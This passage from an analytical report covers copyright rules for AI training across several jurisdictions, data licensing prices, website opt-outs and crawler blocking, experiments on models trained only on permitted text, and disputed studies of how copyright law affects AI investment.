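Singapore's 2021 Copyright Act gives developers the kind of certainty that China's law lacks. Douzenis rates Singapore's rules the clearest and most flexible of seven Asia-Pacific economies. Sections 243 and 244 allow copying for computational analysis, including commercial training, and copyright owners cannot opt out. But the developer must have lawful access, which it lacks if it gets round a paywall or breaches a database's terms of use. Newspapers in Singapore can therefore keep developers out by charging subscribers, which Japanese law may not let newspapers do.

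India may require payment instead. In December 2025 a government committee proposed a mandatory licence under which developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed. Owners could not refuse, but would receive a share of the revenue from the finished product, and the government would set the rate. This is close to the statutory licence that Peukert favours. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's main association, dissented. The scheme needs legislation, and Douzenis still lists India among the countries where uncertain or restrictive rules could discourage development.

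### Five sets of rules

In the US, publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting in November 2026 for a ruling on whether OpenAI's training was fair use (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The table compares the US position with the other four. Its EU entry on retrieval is based on Szpunar's opinion.

| | Training | Retrieval | Output | Main uncertainty |
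|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Fair use, case by case; trial judges have allowed it for chatbots, but pirated copies are a separate risk | No settled rule; newspapers are suing Perplexity | Infringes if it copies protected expression | Whether lost licence fees or a flood of competing works count as harm |
| EU | Free, except for opted-out works and unlawful sources | Needs lawful access to the article | Infringes if it follows the original's expression too closely | The Court of Justice's ruling, and which opt-outs count |
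| UK | Commercial copying in Britain needs a licence; training abroad does not | Ordinary copyright applies, untested for chatbots | Infringes if it copies a substantial part | Getty's appeal, and whether Parliament changes the law |
| Japan | Free, unless the aim is to reproduce the works or the owner suffers unreasonable harm | Copying for analysis is free; answers may show only minor extracts | Infringes if it is similar to a work and based on it | Whether the exception covers news articles, especially behind paywalls |
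| China | No written exception, but courts have been lenient | No specific rule | The service is liable if it fails to take precautions | Whether training is fair use, and whether official tolerance lasts |

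## Do licences and blocked websites leave developers short of data?

Permission to copy material helps developers only if they can get access to it. In all five jurisdictions, archive owners can put their material behind a paywall and sell access, and website owners can ask AI crawlers to stay away. Many website owners have done so since 2023, after ChatGPT's release made them aware that developers were training on their pages. The damage to AI looks small so far. Researchers who trained models only on permitted text found little or no loss of general knowledge, though they did find gaps in medicine and a few other fields. Most of the controlled tests used models far smaller than the leading ones.

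### What developers buy

Reported prices for training data range from a few cents for a picture to $5,000 for a book. In the table, the prices for News Corp and The New York Times come from Wall Street Journal reports. The others come from lists of deals in *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) and *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026).

| Seller | Buyer | Material | Reported price |
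|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Google | Users' posts and comments | $60 million a year |
| News Corp | OpenAI | Current and archived journalism | More than $250 million over five years |
| The New York Times | Amazon | Articles and recipes | $20–25 million a year |
| HarperCollins | Microsoft | Non-fiction books | $5,000 a title, half of it for the author |
| Freepik, a picture library | AI companies it did not name | About 200 million images | 2–4 cents an image |
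| SourceAudio, a music library | ElevenLabs and Music.AI | Songs cleared for AI training | $10 million over several years |

A photographer with 1,000 pictures in Freepik's library would earn $20–40 from that deal, before Freepik took its share. The price is low because a developer can do without any one photographer's pictures. News Corp can charge far more because it controls several large newspapers and can withhold all of them at once.

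The big record companies and film studios publish fewer prices, and some of their deals cover what users make with AI. In December 2025 Disney agreed to let users of OpenAI's video generator Sora create clips with more than 200 Disney characters. Disney also agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, so the larger sum in that deal went from the rightholder to the AI company.

Most licensing deals cover material that a crawler cannot easily collect. Much of News Corp's journalism is behind a paywall, and Reddit supplies Google with a steady, structured feed of new posts. A licence may also let a chatbot quote articles in its answers, which matters more for retrieval than for training. Developers have much less reason to pay for pages that anyone can read, because they have usually copied them already and expect courts to allow it.

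Even many such deals would delay a leading developer only slightly. Fifty contracts as large as News Corp's would cost $2.5 billion a year, about 6% of what Anthropic was spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, that expense would put a developer about 26 days behind. Probably fewer than fifty news groups could get News Corp's price.

### Who gets no deal

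A contract with a village newspaper can take as much legal work as one with a national daily. If each contract costs $50,000 in lawyers' time, a developer will not license an archive worth $10,000 to it, even if the owner is willing. ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025) adds that small publishers' work may be just as valuable for training but is harder to track and license. It predicts that fewer large publishers will control the supply and fewer large AI companies will control the demand.

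Collecting societies could solve this by licensing thousands of owners' works together. The Copyright Clearance Center in the US, the Copyright Agency in Australia and VG WORT in Germany have begun to offer AI licences. These mainly cover businesses that use AI internally, so they are of little use to a company that wants to train a chatbot.

Licensing already gives some developers access that others lack. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* that the Wall Street Journal, The Times, Bild, the Washington Post and Le Monde allowed OpenAI's crawlers but disallowed its rivals'. A start-up must pay for the same newspapers or go without, while OpenAI spreads the cost over hundreds of millions of users.

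### Why websites turn crawlers away

Website owners have long let search engines copy their pages because the engines send them readers, but AI crawlers send very few. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites mid-2025 figures from Cloudflare, a company that carries more than 16% of the world's internet traffic. Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, while OpenAI's crawler fetched 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000.

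Most website owners who object to crawling use robots.txt, which works only if crawlers obey it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two 2025 studies in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive, obeyed the file. Other operators may comply less. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), a study of how start-ups treat AI crawlers, cites an experiment in which compliance varied with the type of bot.

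Owners can also forbid copying in their terms of use, which may give them a claim for breach of contract. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that it had collected users' posts in breach of Reddit's user agreement. Anthropic disputes the claim. Crawlers seldom comply with such terms because they are hard for software to interpret.

Cloudflare can enforce a website's refusal to be crawled, because visitors' requests pass through its computers before they reach the site. In July 2025 it began to block AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites, where previously they were let in unless the owner acted to block them. Over the following six months, nearly seven times as many sites blocked AI crawlers as blocked search engines. Cloudflare has since added a line to the robots.txt files it manages, stating separate preferences for search, AI answers and AI training.

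Some site owners want AI crawlers to visit, since a shop gains if a chatbot recommends its products. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* cites research that found a small but growing number of sites explicitly inviting them. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, 4% of shopping sites blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with more than 14% of news and entertainment sites.

### How much of the web is closed

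The Data Provenance Initiative made the first large measurement of these restrictions. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) used archived robots.txt files and terms of use to track, month by month, the restrictions on 14,000 web domains that had supplied three public collections of training text. In mid-2023, about 1% of the text came from sites that fully blocked at least one AI organisation's crawler. By April 2024 the share was 5–7%. Among the largest sources, it rose from less than 3% to 20–33% over the same period.

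Those figures overstate what any single developer lost, because a site counted as closed if it blocked even one of the organisations. Owners tended to block the crawlers they had heard of. In one of the collections, sites that blocked OpenAI held 26% of the text from the largest sources, while sites that blocked Meta held 4%.

Longpre and colleagues predicted that robots.txt would close another 2–4% of the text by April 2025. A later measurement roughly agrees, since applying the opt-outs of January 2025 to a different collection removed 8% of it. Growth then seems to have slowed. In late summer 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the million most visited websites, with these results for OpenAI's training crawler:

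| Group of websites | Share that blocked the crawler |
|---|---|
| Top million | 10.6% |
| Top 100,000 | 13.4% |
| Top thousand | 25.2% |
| News outlets | 34.2% |
| News outlets rated highly factual | 55.4% |
| News outlets rated low for factual reporting | 3.7% |

About 4% of the top million websites blocked even Google's search crawler, so some site owners were blocking all crawlers rather than objecting to AI in particular.

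A much larger part of the web is closed if terms of use count. Longpre and colleagues found that 45% of the text in one collection came from sites whose terms restricted crawling or AI use. European courts have not yet settled whether such terms are valid opt-outs. If they are, a developer that must respect them could lose several times as much text as one that must respect only robots.txt. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), which describes a Dutch training collection, also reports that no available crawler recognises every kind of machine-readable opt-out with an acceptable error rate.

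When a site blocks a crawler, developers keep the copies they already hold. Common Crawl's public archive goes back to 2008, and text derived from it made up over 80% of the training data for GPT-3 and the Llama models. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages taken from that archive. By August 2025, sites had blocked Common Crawl from the pages that supplied more than 20% of the sampled text gathered before 2024. The sample covered only popular sites, which block more often, so the share for the whole collection is probably lower.

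New text is harder to replace, and the blocks change its make-up. In FineWeb, the larger collection from which FineWeb-Edu comes, the share of text from highly factual news outlets fell from 0.46% in the 2020 release to 0.26% in the 2025 release. FineWeb's general quality held up, though. The share of its text that passed a model's grading for educational value was 8.3% before 2022 and 9.7% afterwards.

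### What a model loses when it respects opt-outs

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested the effect directly in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* They filtered FineWeb-Edu to remove every page whose site blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, which cut the text by 8%. Then they trained two otherwise identical models, one on the full collection and one on the filtered version. Each had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

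On ten standard tests of general knowledge and common sense, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5% and the model trained on permitted text averaged 42.8%. The difference is no more than noise. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well took out another 4% of the text, and the average was 42.6%.

Other websites often repeat what the blocked ones published. In the full collection, 0.35% of pages shared a run of 50 words with a page from the New York Times website. In the filtered collection, 0.27% still did, mostly because other sites had republished the articles. Facts, which copyright does not cover, are even easier to find elsewhere than the exact wording.

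The model trained on permitted text did worse on facts that usually appear in tables and lists, and was misled more often by false statements written to deceive it. It also scored slightly lower on questions about details in specific New York Times articles, 27.5% against 28.9%.

The clearest loss was in medicine. In a second experiment, the researchers took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without medical pages from sites that had opted out. The medical pages raised its score on a set of public health and science facts from 44.5% to 46.9%, and on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%. In a training run about a seventeenth as long, adding the same pages made no consistent difference. The loss from excluding them may therefore grow with the amount of training, although two runs are too few to establish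 a trend.

The experiment's design makes opt-outs look less harmful, because both models were trained on the same amount of text. It measures the effect of losing certain kinds of text, but not the effect of having less text overall. A company that already trains on everything it can find would have 8% less text if it honoured opt-outs, or would have to train on some pages more than once.

Apertus, a Swiss public project, has applied the same rule to much larger models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). If a site blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, the team also removed pages that Common Crawl had collected from it years earlier. This reduced the English text by about 8% and the text in other languages by about 4%.

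*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the models' successors, released in October 2026. The table compares the smaller successor with three other models of similar size, as they were before the final training stages that turn a model into an assistant.

| Model | Exam questions in many subjects | Average on reasoning, mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 62.9% | 53.1% |
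| OLMo 3 7B, from an American non-profit | 59.4% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, from Meta | 60.7% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, from Alibaba | 76.7% | 71.9% |

Apertus beat a 2024 model from Meta, a company that had trained on pirated books, and roughly matched OLMo 3. It was far behind Qwen3.5, and the larger Apertus model scored well below a Qwen3.5 model less than half its size. These models differ in budget, training methods and data mix, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the gap is due to opt-outs. But OLMo 3 trails Qwen3.5 by a similar distance, which suggests that money and methods explain most of it. Less than two years passed between Meta's Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.5, and blocking became common in that time, yet Qwen3.5 scored 16 points higher on exam questions.

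Apertus also shows that the amount of data lost depends heavily on how developers treat websites whose preferences are unknown. In a large collection of web pages with pictures, removing the sites known to have opted out cut about 2% of the material. Keeping only sites that appeared in a database of robots.txt files would have cut about 96%, because most sites were not in the database. A law that makes developers check every site before copying would therefore leave them with far less data than one that allows copying unless a site has opted out.

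The project also addressed memorisation, over which the Munich court ruled against OpenAI. During training, the software skips some words at random when it corrects the model's predictions, so the model never learns a long passage exactly. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that this suppressed word-for-word recall, even of text the model had seen 128 times, without harming its performance on other tasks.

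### Training on openly licensed text alone

Some developers go further and use only text that is out of copyright or that its owner has released for anyone to reuse. This would satisfy even the strictest copyright law, including Britain's. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources for *The Common Pile v0.1*. The collection includes research papers, court decisions, patents, old books, open-source code and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos.

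The researchers first trained small models with 1.7 billion weights, each on 28 billion tokens from a different collection. The model trained on the Common Pile beat the one trained on FineWeb on exam questions and school science. It did clearly worse on everyday common sense, such as choosing the most likely next step in a household task. The Common Pile has few personal blogs and hobby sites, where people write about such things.

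The team then trained two models with 7 billion weights each. The first was trained on a trillion tokens and beat 2023 models of the same size and amount of training, including Meta's first Llama model, on more than half of the tests. It was especially good at writing code. The second was trained on two trillion tokens and was competitive with Llama 2. The team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach that total.

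The supply of openly licensed text is the main obstacle to larger models. Eight terabytes is about two trillion tokens, at roughly four characters a token. Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model from Alibaba, was trained on 36 trillion and did better on most of the same tests. Much less openly licensed text is available in other languages. *The German Commons* (Gienapp et al., 2025) collected 154 billion tokens of it in German, about 1% of the amount used to train Apertus.

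Small firms that adapt a ready-made model to a specialist task need much less text, but they still lose some accuracy when they use only openly licensed text. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) compares a small model further trained on 2,657 articles with the same model trained only on the 1,431 that had permissive licences. Accuracy was 1.2 percentage points lower with the smaller set, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 2.1. The firm in Leeds that builds a tool for surveyors could probably accept that loss, but it might matter in medicine.

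### Text that models make for themselves

Developers would need substitutes for web text even without copyright disputes. According to Silicon Canals, Epoch AI forecast that training collections would be as large as all public human-written text between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Blocked websites and opt-outs bring that date closer.

One substitute is synthetic data, text that a model writes for training. A model can rewrite a poorly written page as a clear explanation, translate it or turn it into questions and answers. The Apertus team used web pages translated by another model for about 6% of the text in the last main stage of training. Synthetic data can help a model learn more efficiently from existing knowledge, but it can't supply last week's election result or the findings of an unpublished clinical trial.

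The legal status of synthetic text is also unclear. Kandpal and colleagues left it out of the Common Pile because no court has settled whether the output of a model trained on unlicensed works can carry an open licence. A developer that wants to avoid copyright risk completely would need to generate synthetic text with a model trained only on permitted text.

Reinforcement learning needs even less human writing. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Xu and colleagues trained a model this way on about 16,000 mathematics problems. In each of 200 steps, the model made eight attempts at each of 64 problems, or more than 100,000 attempts in total. If the problems averaged 100 words, the whole set was about as long as 16 novels, and a developer could license or commission that much text.

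This method accounts for much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming, where a program can easily check the result. It works less well for a legal argument or a short story, because nobody can write a program that reliably measures their quality. It is also better at teaching a model to use facts than at teaching it new ones.

The substitutes are therefore strongest in mathematics and code, where opt-outs did little harm. In medicine, where Fan and colleagues found a clear gap, developers still need the publishers' text. But a few large companies dominate medical publishing, so a handful of licences could fill much of the gap. A chatbot can also look up a licensed article to answer a question without having trained on it.

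Yang and Zhang assume that human work improves models more than AI-made work does. This assumption looks doubtful for mathematics and code, but much more plausible for news, medicine and photography.

### Creators who stop sharing

Blocks and licences affect who may use existing work. Creators can also respond to AI training by sharing less in future. Alexander Staub, Christian Peukert and three colleagues measured this on the photography site Unsplash, which in 2020 released 25,000 of its users' pictures for training commercial AI. Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* summarises the findings. The researchers compared photographers whose pictures were in the release with similar photographers whose pictures were not. The two groups had behaved alike before the release.

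Afterwards, the photographers whose work was in the release uploaded about 40% fewer new pictures than the others, and more of them left the site. Professionals reacted more strongly than amateurs. The gap widened after August 2022, when image generators such as Stable Diffusion became widely available and photographers could see what the training was for.

The effect on Unsplash as a whole was much smaller, because most photographers were not in the release. The variety of new pictures fell by about 4% over three years. Today, however, developers train on almost everything on the open web, so few unaffected creators are left to make up for those who withdraw. But Unsplash named the pictures it had released, while most creators now do not know whether a model has used their work. Rules that force developers to disclose their training data could lead more creators to withdraw if they are not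 also paid.

The 40% is about twice the 21% that Peukert assumed. Using it in his model would roughly double the advantage of a statutory licence over free training. But Unsplash may not represent other kinds of work, because its contributors were giving their pictures away. People who sell their work or write for an employer may be slower to stop.

The photographers also did not necessarily take fewer pictures. Many posted on Instagram too, and their activity there did not change significantly. They were three times as likely as others to join Unsplash's paid service, which bars AI training. So some of their new work exists, but a developer would need their agreement to use it.

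*Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* presents an economic model that gives a reason to expect less of a decline. In the model, people contribute to a shared resource, such as a site where volunteers answer questions, because they want it to be good. When AI supplies similar contributions, people have more reason to make the ones that take more effort, and overall quality rises. That motive probably describes volunteers who answer programming questions better than it describes professional photographers, who may lose clients to image generators trained partly on their pictures.

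## Do stricter countries lose AI investment?

A country with strict copyright law may lose AI companies, because developers can train models somewhere else. Technology trade groups often use this argument against tighter rules, and they have paid for some of the studies behind it. Countries with looser rules have more AI patents and start-ups on average, but the studies do not show that copyright is the reason. British start-ups that think about leaving the country give funding and customers as reasons more often than regulation.

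### Four studies and who paid for them

Christian Peukert's *Copyright and the Dynamics of Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which several other studies cite, groups countries by how much copying their law allows and compares AI innovation across the groups. Peukert also proposed a statutory licence to the European Parliament. *How Copyright Frameworks Influence AI Competitiveness* (2026), by the consultancy Oxford Economics, compares seven Asia-Pacific economies. Implement Consulting Group's *The TDM equation* (Thelle, Tranholm-Mikkelsen and Andersen, 2026) estimates what tighter rules would cost the EU. Another consultancy, Europe Economics, did the same for Britain, based partly on a poll, according to Advanced Television's *Copyright, AI regulation important to UK investment* (2025). The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies,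 paid for the EU and British studies.

| Study | Method | Main result | Paid for by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peukert | Regression across three groups of countries | Permissive countries produce 38% more AI patents and 32% more AI ventures a month | No client; university research |
| Oxford Economics | Legal ratings set beside AI performance | Countries with clear, flexible rules tend to do better, mainly in research | No client named on its website |
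| Thelle and colleagues | Economic projection | €600 billion a year at risk in the EU | CCIA Europe and Google |
| Europe Economics | Poll of 500 people in British AI, plus scenarios | £0.8–1.8 billion a year less investment in Britain | CCIA's research centre |

These studies are less independent than they look. Douzenis, of Oxford Economics, quotes figures of 38% and 32% without naming their source, but they match Peukert's exactly. Thelle and colleagues reprint Peukert's charts and cite him to support their estimate of lost AI production.

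### What the regression can show

Peukert describes his three groups in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank. "Green" countries, including the US, Japan and the UK, have broad exceptions. Most EU countries are "yellow" because they allow text and data mining with restrictions. "Red" countries, including most of South America, let people copy only excerpts. He counted AI research papers, contributions to open-source AI projects, AI patents and new AI companies, and used a regression to estimate the gap between the groups after allowing for differences in income, population and research spending.

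Those controls leave out venture capital, computing power and electricity prices, so the estimated effect of copyright law can include the effects of these factors. In his study for the European Parliament, Peukert calls the link a correlation and writes that it is difficult to separate copyright from other differences between countries.

In that study he also estimates that papers, patents and start-ups grow about 0.5% faster in countries with exceptions, but he doesn't say over what period. A 38% gap would take about five and a half years to open at 0.5% a month, or 65 years at 0.5% a year.

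One unusual country can also create a gap between averages. Suppose that, after the adjustments, nine of ten permissive countries produce as many AI start-ups as the average restrictive country, and the tenth, the US, produces 4.2 times as many. The permissive group then averages 32% more, although copyright made no difference in nine of the ten. Peukert's article does not give the result without the US.

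Peukert's treatment of Britain is the most doubtful part. He ranks Britain as more permissive than the EU, but the UK government states that commercial developers usually need permission to train on copyrighted works in Britain, which makes British law stricter for companies than the law in most of the EU. The ranking makes more sense for academic papers, since the British exception covers university research, but it makes little sense for start-ups. Britain has the world's third-largest AI sector, so moving it into a stricter group would probably shrink the gap. Europe Economics classifies Britain the other way, as a country without the protection that companies enjoy in the EU, Japan and the US. Campaigners for looser rules can therefore cite both studies as evidence, even though the first treats Britain as a permissive country that succeeds and the second as a restrictive one that fails.

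The data may also favour the US. According to Thelle and colleagues, Peukert took his patent data from the US patent office and his start-up data from Crunchbase, an American database. Both sources probably cover American firms best, partly because companies tend to file patents in their home country.

A stronger test would follow countries as they change their laws. Japan widened its copyright exception in 2018, the EU adopted its directive in 2019 and Singapore passed its exception in 2021. A researcher could compare start-ups that train on text and pictures with start-ups in the same country that train on data copyright hardly covers, such as readings from factory sensors. Scarce capital or expensive electricity would hold back both groups, so if only the first group grew faster after the law changed, the new law would be the likely cause. None of the four studies makes this comparison.

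Other cross-country results have the same weakness. UK officials cite American research in which technology and hardware firms in countries with fair use spent 5.25% more on research and development. They also cite a CCIA finding that countries with flexible rules attract more AI investment for their size, but note that this finding does not imply causation.

### Seven Asian economies and one Atlantic gap

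Oxford Economics rated the copyright law of Australia, India, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Thailand, and compared the ratings with each country's research, digital infrastructure, AI adoption and general AI industry readiness. Singapore was rated the most flexible on copyright and does well on all four measures. But even if copyright had no effect, the country with the most flexible law would have a one-in-seven chance of ranking first for AI. Singapore is also far richer than India, Malaysia or Thailand. Douzenis finds that those three countries have less certain copyright rules, but also shortages of infrastructure, talent or investment.

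Australia is the most informative case. It has the least flexible law of the seven and a modest record in frontier research, yet it has invested heavily in data centres and adopted AI widely. A strict training rule may therefore accompany less model development without holding back the use of AI, since Australians can use models trained elsewhere.

Oscar Guinea, an economist at a Brussels think tank, blames limits on data for much of Europe's lag in AI. Writing for CEPA, he reports that American companies and investors put more than €101 billion into AI in 2024, against €18 billion in Europe. For generative AI, the figures were €27 billion and €1.3 billion. The American lead is about sixfold for AI as a whole and twentyfold for generative AI, which depends most on copyrighted text and pictures. This pattern fits his explanation, but it fits a shortage of money equally well, because generative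 AI also needs the most computing power. Guinea does not test the alternatives. Japan has a broader copyright exception than any EU country, but it has no frontier developer either.

### Where €600 billion comes from

Thelle and colleagues estimate that generative AI could add €1.65 trillion a year to the EU economy after ten years. Businesses that use AI would contribute €1.2 trillion of this, faster research €250 billion and the production of AI in Europe €200 billion. They then subtract the cost of a stricter regime, such as one with compulsory licensing or opt-outs that are hard to follow.

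| Loss | Amount a year | What the estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Slower adoption | €175 billion | Businesses adopt AI one year later |
| Weaker models | €275 billion | Europeans have to use less capable models |
| Less research | €90 billion | Researchers face the same delay and the same weaker models |
| Less AI production | €60 billion | European companies sell fewer models and applications |

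The one-year delay is an assumption, not a finding. The loss is so large because it is estimated for a year when adoption is still climbing steeply. Once adoption levels off, a country that started a year late has almost caught up, and most of the annual loss disappears.

The evidence for the largest loss, from weaker models, comes from an experiment by the Swiss Apertus project. A model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 0.51 to 0.25 when the team removed data without suitable licences. But the team filtered only the examples for fine-tuning, the later and much shorter stage in which a model learns to follow instructions. Both versions started from the same model, already trained on 10 trillion tokens of text from which the project had removed sites that opted out. The experiment therefore shows how much a few good examples matter, and a developer could license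 or write replacements for them. On simpler tasks, the same filter did almost no harm. Fan and colleagues ran experiments closer to the legal question, removing web pages from the main stage of training, and found little loss of general knowledge.

A Norwegian study that Thelle and colleagues cite is better evidence for their case. Models trained on a smaller collection that left out some protected works did 21% worse on language tests and 23% worse on tests of world knowledge. Developers have far less Norwegian text than English, so each lost source matters more. Strict rules may therefore do the most harm to models for small languages, which foreign developers have less reason to build well.

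Europeans would lose the €275 billion only if they could not use the best models from abroad. A rule that applied only to training inside the EU would still allow American models to be sold there. A loss of that size would require either a rule that also covers imported models or a decision by foreign companies to stay out of the EU.

The starting figure is also a high estimate. The €1.2 trillion from adoption corresponds to extra growth of about 0.8% a year, but Thelle and colleagues expect only about 0.35% after subtracting growth that other technologies would have brought anyway. If the losses from slower adoption and weaker models shrink in proportion, they fall from €450 billion to about €200 billion a year.

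### Why British companies leave

Europe Economics estimates that Britain would attract £3.2 billion a year of investment in AI that relies on text and data mining if it had a copyright exception for commercial mining, and £1.4–2.4 billion without one. The difference equals 20–40% of the AI investment expected in Britain. For the study, the polling firm JL Partners surveyed 500 developers, investors and others in the industry. Their answers are informed guesses about how they would behave under a law that would benefit many of them.

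Britain's AI sector has grown quickly without the exception, more than doubling its output in 2024 to about £12 billion. Although Britain's share of notable models fell from about 11% to none, the sector could still grow because most British AI companies sell services, build specialist tools or adapt models made elsewhere, rather than train general-purpose models.

UK officials also cite a 2025 survey by Tech Nation, a network for start-ups, in which about one in three British AI start-ups were considering relocating. Of those, over 25% gave better funding or a larger market as a main reason, and over 10% gave the regulatory environment, which is about 3% of all the start-ups. Regulation also includes data protection, employment and tax rules, and some start-ups that consider leaving will stay, so even fewer would leave because of copyright.

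But a survey about relocating offices misses companies that, like Stability AI, move only their training abroad. Doing so costs little for a company that already rents its computing power, and it barely delays the model. Others find it harder to move. Thelle and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which legal uncertainty led European researchers to abandon text and data mining projects or move them to the US.

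Frontier AI development, as distinct from training, contributes about £2 billion a year to the British economy. UK officials think that if the law became stricter, some of this development could leave, and they would expect no frontier training in Britain. They think a broad exception could in theory attract frontier training, but only if Britain also removed other barriers, such as its energy costs.

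### Rules that follow a model across borders

A country's copyright law applies only within its borders, so strict rules on AI training put its own developers at a disadvantage to foreign ones, who can still sell models there that were trained under looser rules. A government that wants to remove this disadvantage has to regulate the sale of models.

Britain considered two ways to apply its copyright law to models trained abroad, under its option to strengthen copyright. Parliament could widen the rule against importing infringing copies, which is at issue in Getty's appeal against Stability AI. Or it could require developers to comply with British copyright law before selling a model in Britain. Either way, developers would have to publish details of their training data, possibly under the supervision of a new regulator.

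The EU has chosen a milder condition in the AI Act, which requires developers to respect European opt-outs wherever they train their models. According to recital 106, the aim is to prevent anyone from gaining an advantage from looser law abroad. The US government now takes the opposite view of training (Constantin 2026, *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*). If American courts agree with their government, a developer could lawfully train in New York on a French newspaper that had opted out, and still break the EU's rule by selling the model in Paris.

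A rule that applies to every model sold in a market, wherever it was trained, removes one reason to relocate. If European opt-outs work this way, a developer gains nothing in Europe by moving its training from Paris to Virginia. It still gains elsewhere, because in Brazil or India, for example, it can sell a model trained on opted-out works in competition with European models trained without them.

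### When a developer would stay away

A market-access rule is more likely to drive developers out of a small market than a large one. Suppose a developer sells $40 billion of AI services a year and keeps half of that after running costs. Licences for all its training data would cost $3 billion a year, however few countries require them. If Britain accounts for 3% of sales, leaving would cost the developer $600 million a year, which is less than the licences, so it would leave or sell Britain an older or weaker model trained on licensed data. If the EU accounts for 20% of sales, leaving would cost $4 billion a year, so the developer would pay for the licences.

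A medium-sized country acting alone is likely to get AI models later instead of collecting royalties, while a large bloc can impose the same rule without losing its suppliers. Britain could enforce a strict rule more easily if the EU had one too, or if American courts began to require licences, because developers would already have paid for them.

The EU's opt-out rule costs developers far less. UK officials note that leading developers have not withdrawn models from the EU because of its transparency requirements. Meta held back a Llama model in 2024, but it blamed unpredictable European regulation in general. In the Europe Economics poll, 83% of respondents thought a transparency requirement would probably delay AI services in Britain. The effect would depend on what developers had to disclose, because a summary of sources takes little work, while a list of every protected work in the training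 data may be impossible to produce.

If developers withdrew, British businesses would suffer more than British model-makers. A start-up that builds a legal assistant on a foreign model would have to switch to a weaker one, and so would its customers. Think tanks disagree about how likely this is. The Centre for British Progress predicts that full licensing would greatly harm adoption, while the Social Market Foundation expects adoption to continue quickly whatever Britain decides. Withdrawal would also leave copyright owners unpaid, because developers would keep training on their works abroad and owe them nothing in Britain.

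Peukert argues for a European royalty even though most of the developers are American. If Europeans prefer AI that knows their languages and news, foreign companies have a commercial reason to train on European works and to pay a modest fee for a steady supply of them. He thinks the argument is weaker if a few foreign firms dominate the market or the collecting system wastes much of the money.

### The argument from China

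US commentators worry less that developers will move abroad than that foreign rivals will overtake them. Just Security's *AI Copyright Wars Threaten U.S. Technological Primacy*, written after the Anthropic and Meta rulings of June 2025, argues that strict enforcement would restrict American developers but not Chinese ones, so Chinese models would win customers abroad and spread looser copyright norms. Tim Hwang and Joshua Levine add in Lawfare that the Chinese government helps its developers obtain high-quality datasets. A 2024 article in The Republic warned that copyright damages could destroy American developers, and that Japan and Israel hoped to attract their work with friendlier rules.

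The US government adopted much of this reasoning on 1 September 2026, when the Justice Department filed a statement in the newspapers' and authors' case against OpenAI. The department urged Judge Sidney Stein to treat training as fair use, though he is free to disagree. *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) reports that the department called AI critical to national security. *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026) reports that it also argued paid licensing would put American companies at a competitive disadvantage. Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, thinks the department mostly got the law right, and notes that it separates training from any infringing answers a model later gives.

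Copyright advocates reply that national security is the wrong test. Illusion of More's *Inapt Mixing of National Defense with Copyright Law Raises Broader Questions* objects that national security has nothing to do with the fair use defence, whose four factors do not include it. A second article on the same blog, *Copyright and AI in a World of Whiplash Public Policy*, contends that a country that treats authors' works as raw material imitates China instead of beating it. Chamberlain (2025), in *AI's national security facade threatens American intellectual property*, argues that military AI needs specialised data such as satellite images and weather records, not television dramas. That argument is good for a system that spots tanks from the air, but weaker for a general-purpose model that helps analysts read reports in many languages, because such a model learns from ordinary writing.

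How much stricter rules disadvantage developers depends on what licences cost. Suppose American developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones and their computing power grows 2.5-fold a year. Spending 10% of their budgets on licences would use up about six weeks of that lead, and spending half would put them behind. Developers' bills so far have been much closer to 10%, and American trial judges have allowed the training of chatbots without licences. The argument about losing ground to China is therefore mainly about what would happen if American developers lost in court and faced enormous damages.

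Copyright owners can also sue Chinese companies that sell in the US, as Hollywood studios have done with MiniMax. A market-access rule would apply equally to Chinese and American models sold in the US. It would not affect Chinese sales in other countries or the Chinese army's use of AI, which worry the national security writers most.

### Compelling licences for national defence

Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, wants the president to use the Defense Production Act so that copyright owners are paid but can't stop or bankrupt AI developers (*Anthropic's Settlement Shows the U.S. Can't Afford AI Copyright Lawsuits*, 2025). Congress passed the Act during the Korean War so that the government could direct private industry to meet military needs, and it lets the president allocate materials and services in the interest of national defence.

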